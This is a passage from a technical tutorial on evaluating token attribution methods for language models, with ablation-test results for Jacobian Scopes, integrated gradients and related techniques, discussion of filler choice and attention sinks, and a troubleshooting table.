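Dividing by the width of the range, 0.15, gives an average change of −1.57 for the highest-scored tokens and −0.28 for random tokens. On average, removing the highest-scored tokens therefore divides the target's probability by about 4.8, while removing random tokens divides it by about 1.3.

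We should repeat the random removal many times, since a single draw may include an important word. The percentages also don't work for a prompt as short as "Can you stop the dog from", where 5% is less than one token, so there we can remove the words one at a time.

### Results on six small models

Liu and colleagues ran this test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of narrative passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. The other dataset contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the model has to predict the last word of the translation. The target is always the correct word, even when the model would have chosen another.

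More negative numbers are better. The standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02.

| Model and task | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.10 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −0.30 | −0.93 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.67 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
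| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.35 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.64 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
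| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41 | −0.91 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.43 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.20 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

The published formula is unclear about whether these figures were divided by 0.15, so they are safer for comparing methods than for judging how far the probability fell.

Every method beats random removal, usually by a wide margin. The differences between gradient methods are much smaller. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, gradient times input beats random removal by 1.02, and the Fisher Scope beats gradient times input by 0.04.

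The Semantic Scope, which is the length of the target vector, beats gradient times input in six settings and loses in the other six. It loses in all four Qwen settings, by 0.04 to 0.11. So these results give no general reason to prefer the Semantic Scope. They also don't test the signed dot product, because this version of gradient times input takes the length of the entry-by-entry product.

Liu and colleagues also compared the best Scope with the best baseline passage by passage. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12 settings. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation, the difference could be chance, and for Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients did better by 0.145. That figure is hard to reconcile with the averages above, where both methods score −1.20, and it may come from a different run.

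Choosing the best of three Scopes on the same passages gives them an extra chance to win, but this can't explain much of the result, because the Fisher Scope alone beats or ties the best baseline in every row of the table.

### Why ignoring the target works so well

The test measures the probability of one particular word, but the Fisher and Temperature Scopes don't use that word. Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to causal importance than influence on a single logit, though there are also less interesting explanations.

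The Semantic Scope is poorly matched to this test because it starts from the target's logit, while the test records the target's log-probability, which also depends on every competing logit. When only two words are likely, the gradient of the target's log-probability lies along the difference between their unembedding vectors, and so does the Fisher Scope's starting vector. Carrying either vector back gives the same relative lengths across the prompt, so both rank the tokens identically, whichever of the two words is the target. Liu and colleagues didn't include a target-specific method that starts from the gradient of the log-probability, which would be a fairer comparison.

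The Jacobians may also make the starting vector less important. If the final state responds to small changes mostly along one direction a, then Jₜ is roughly a bₜᵀ for some vector bₜ at each position, and

‖Jₜᵀ v‖ ≈ |a · v| ‖bₜ‖

The first factor is the same for every token, so every v that isn't perpendicular to a gives the same ranking. Real Jacobians aren't this simple, but the low effective ranks described in the last section suggest they may come close in some models.

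Removing a fifth of a passage can damage the prediction of almost any word. The tokens that matter most for "barking" may largely be the same ones that matter for "crying". To find which tokens favour one word over the other, we need to record the difference between the two words' log-probabilities after each removal.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that tempt models into false answers. They scored each token by applying integrated gradients to the true answer's log-probability minus the false answer's. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the models favour the true answer more, and removing those with the most positive scores made them favour it less. This is a stronger result than a fall in one word's probability, because indiscriminate damage to the prompt wouldn't be expected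 to shift the preference one way for negative scores and the other way for positive ones.

### What to put in the gap

A position with a zero vector is still part of the prompt. In the two-token model, setting the first token's vector to zero leaves it with half of the attention weight, and the foil's logit is 1.5. Deleting the token gives all the attention to the second token, and the foil's logit rises to 2. The target's logit is 0 either way, but its probability is 0.18 when the first token is zeroed and 0.12 when it is deleted.

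No real token has an embedding of zero, so some of the measured damage may come from the strange input and not from the missing word. Liu and colleagues reran their benchmark with each model family's padding token, a filler used to make texts the same length. They kept the padded positions visible to attention. A Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings, and the order on LLaMA and Qwen was much the same as before. On Gemma it wasn't:

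| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zero vectors | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.20 | −0.42 |
| Gradient times input | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |

The Temperature Scope went from the worst of the five methods to the best. In the rerun on Gemma-3 1B, all five methods were within 0.02 of one another on each dataset, although integrated gradients had been far behind on LAMBADA with zero vectors as filler. Gradient scores still beat random removal after the change of filler, but the finer rankings on Gemma don't hold.

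In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) studied the choice of filler on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, removed the rest and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highest-scoring tokens beat, so useless scores should have a win rate of about 50%.

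In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. When the researchers replaced the other words with words from other reviews instead of deleting them, the same two words preserved 39% of the signal and the win rate fell to 68%.

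Some differences were much larger. For Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement words. For Qwen on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but for most models replacement gave higher rates on long film reviews, where removing 80% of the text leaves very little.

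In 18 of the 56 English settings with deletion, the scored tokens did worse than random ones, mostly when the scores came from gradients. Gradients often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. On the sentence task, the win rate of GPT-2's gradient scores ranged from 15% to 69% across three wordings of the instructions.

These results look worse for gradients than those of Liu and colleagues, partly because keeping a fifth of the tokens is a harsher test than removing a fifth. Padding also seems to work badly in the harsher test. On short film reviews, it cut the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores from 60% to 13% and of its gradient scores from 53% to 22%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two ways of removing tokens, comparing with random sets of the same size each time, and treating any disagreement as real uncertainty about the scores.

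Some tests instead remove tokens at random, keeping each token with a probability set by its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in these tests a method with higher average scores keeps more of the prompt and can look better for that reason alone. Removing a fixed percentage of tokens avoids this problem.

### Tokens that depend on one another

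The effect of removing several tokens can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the two-token model with its foil, the target starts with a probability of 0.562. Setting the first token to zero lowers the target's log-probability by 1.13, and setting the second to zero raises it by 0.37. These changes add up to a fall of 0.75, but setting both tokens to zero lowers the log-probability by only 0.12, because both logits are then zero and the target and foil are equally likely.

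Redundant tokens cause the opposite error. If a prompt contains both "dog" and "puppy", either word might be enough for the model to predict "barking". Removing one then changes little, and only removing both shows that the prediction depended on at least one of them. The prediction also may not need a fact to be in the prompt at all. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every method tested, because models can produce plausible text from memory. A small fall in probability therefore doesn't prove that a token had no influence on the original run.

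Removing the top-ranked tokens can cause a large drop in accuracy even when the ranking misses other important tokens. In *DMDIntel* (2026), masking the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy on a hate-speech dataset, but the method mostly picked out a few explicit slurs and missed less obvious words that also mattered.

Running the test in reverse, as Hou and Castanon did, can reveal such omissions. If the list leaves out something the prediction depends on, the prediction will recover slowly as we restore the highest-scored tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) runs the test in both directions on models that read images and text. It ranks the tokens, divides them into at most 20 groups and removes or restores one group at a time, so each curve takes at most 21 forward passes. It never removes the markers that separate the turns of a chat, since removing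 them could stop a model from answering at all. For signed scores, I would not rank by absolute value as it does, because that mixes tokens that support the answer with tokens that count against it.

### Attention sinks

A common explanation for why early tokens become attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go where it has little effect. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose content adds almost nothing, and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the prompt. If we delete the first token, the remaining weights grow tenfold, and the head writes ten times as much to the residual stream.

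The first token can therefore have a high score and pass the ablation test even if its meaning has no bearing on the prediction. Liu and colleagues saw high scores for early tokens in their forecasts of a random walk and attributed them to attention sinks. They also avoided using beginning-of-text or end-of-text tokens as fillers, because these can act as sinks themselves and change the model's behaviour wherever they appear.

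To tell a sink from a meaningful word, we can replace the first word with several unrelated ones. If the score stays high each time, it comes from the position rather than the word. We can then leave that position out of the ranking, as long as we also leave it out of the random removals. Otherwise the random sets will sometimes include the sink, and removing them will do more damage than removing the top-scoring tokens, even if the scores are good.

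### Larger models

Jantsch and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, is closely related to the frozen backward pass. At each attention head, it sends half of the credit through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. In the feed-forward layers, it splits the credit equally between gate and content.

The first test zeroed tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the probability that remained. The second kept only the highest-scored tokens and measured the same probability. The table gives the area under the probability curve from the second test minus that from the first, so higher is better.

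| Method | Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions on a passage, Llama-3.1-8B | Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | Facts, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 | 21.6 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 | 31.0 |

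None of the three ordinary gradient methods did better than random on the 32-billion-parameter model. The model's size probably matters less than the prompts and the share of tokens removed. On Qwen3-4B, which is no bigger than the largest model in the Jacobian Scopes benchmark, the plain gradient and gradient times input also scored slightly below random on the same facts (7.2 and 7.4, against 8.1). These tests also continue well past the first 20% of tokens, where a local slope is less informative.

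The good results for Layer-wise Target Propagation suggest that carrying the unembedding vector back can work on larger models if the backward pass handles attention and gates differently. In a separate run on film reviews, sending all the credit through values and content, which amounts to freezing the attention weights and gates, scored 27.4, while the equal split scored 38.3. However, the method's inventors ran these tests themselves and used zero vectors, which they acknowledge may distort the results.

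When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the prompt can influence the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) combines attributions into a graph to account for this. On two 8-billion-parameter models, the graphs beat direct attribution in all 40 ablation tests, by 11% on average. A single set of target vectors for the final answer would therefore probably miss some of the prompt's influence.

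### The case for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients do poorly in most of these ablation tests, but they performed best overall in the steering study by Nguyen and colleagues. Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal states to change its behaviour. To build the vector, the researchers took 50 examples, each with a good and a bad answer, and used attribution to find the three tokens that most favoured each answer. They replaced those tokens, recorded how the internal states changed and extracted the main direction of change.

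The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text.

| How they chose the tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.1% |
| At random | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad, the average gradient over noisy copies of the input | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 59.8% |

This is reasonable evidence that averaging gradients helps pick out tokens for steering. It contradicts the ablation results less than it seems to. Nguyen and colleagues explained a difference between two answers and used the signs of the scores, whereas Liu and colleagues explained a single logit and discarded the signs. Steering also pools many examples, so errors on individual prompts can partly cancel. The steering experiments didn't include gradient times input or any of the Scopes, and even randomly chosen tokens improved accuracy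 by 2.7 points.

The ablation tests are more relevant for explaining one prediction. But integrated gradients perform so differently across models that they're worth including in a comparison on any new model, if there's enough compute for the extra backward passes.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient disagrees with the finite difference at every step size | A missing transpose, the wrong position or a frozen quantity | Unfreeze everything and test random directions |
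| They disagree only for very small steps | Rounding | Use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic |
| An identity Jacobian doesn't reproduce the logit lens | The wrong normalisation or output matrix | Compare the two calculations step by step |
| Nearly all target vectors are zero | Low precision, or a log-probability already close to its maximum | Raise the precision, or start from the logit |
| The first token scores highest on every prompt | An attention sink | Swap the word, then leave the position out of all rankings |
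| The same tokens score highest for every output word | They affect the whole distribution | Explain the difference between two words' logits |
| Removing a high-scored token changes little | Redundant tokens, an answer from memory or a misleading slope | Remove related tokens together and run the test in reverse |
| Random tokens do as much damage as high-scored ones | Poor scores, or damage from the filler | Try another filler and another scoring method |
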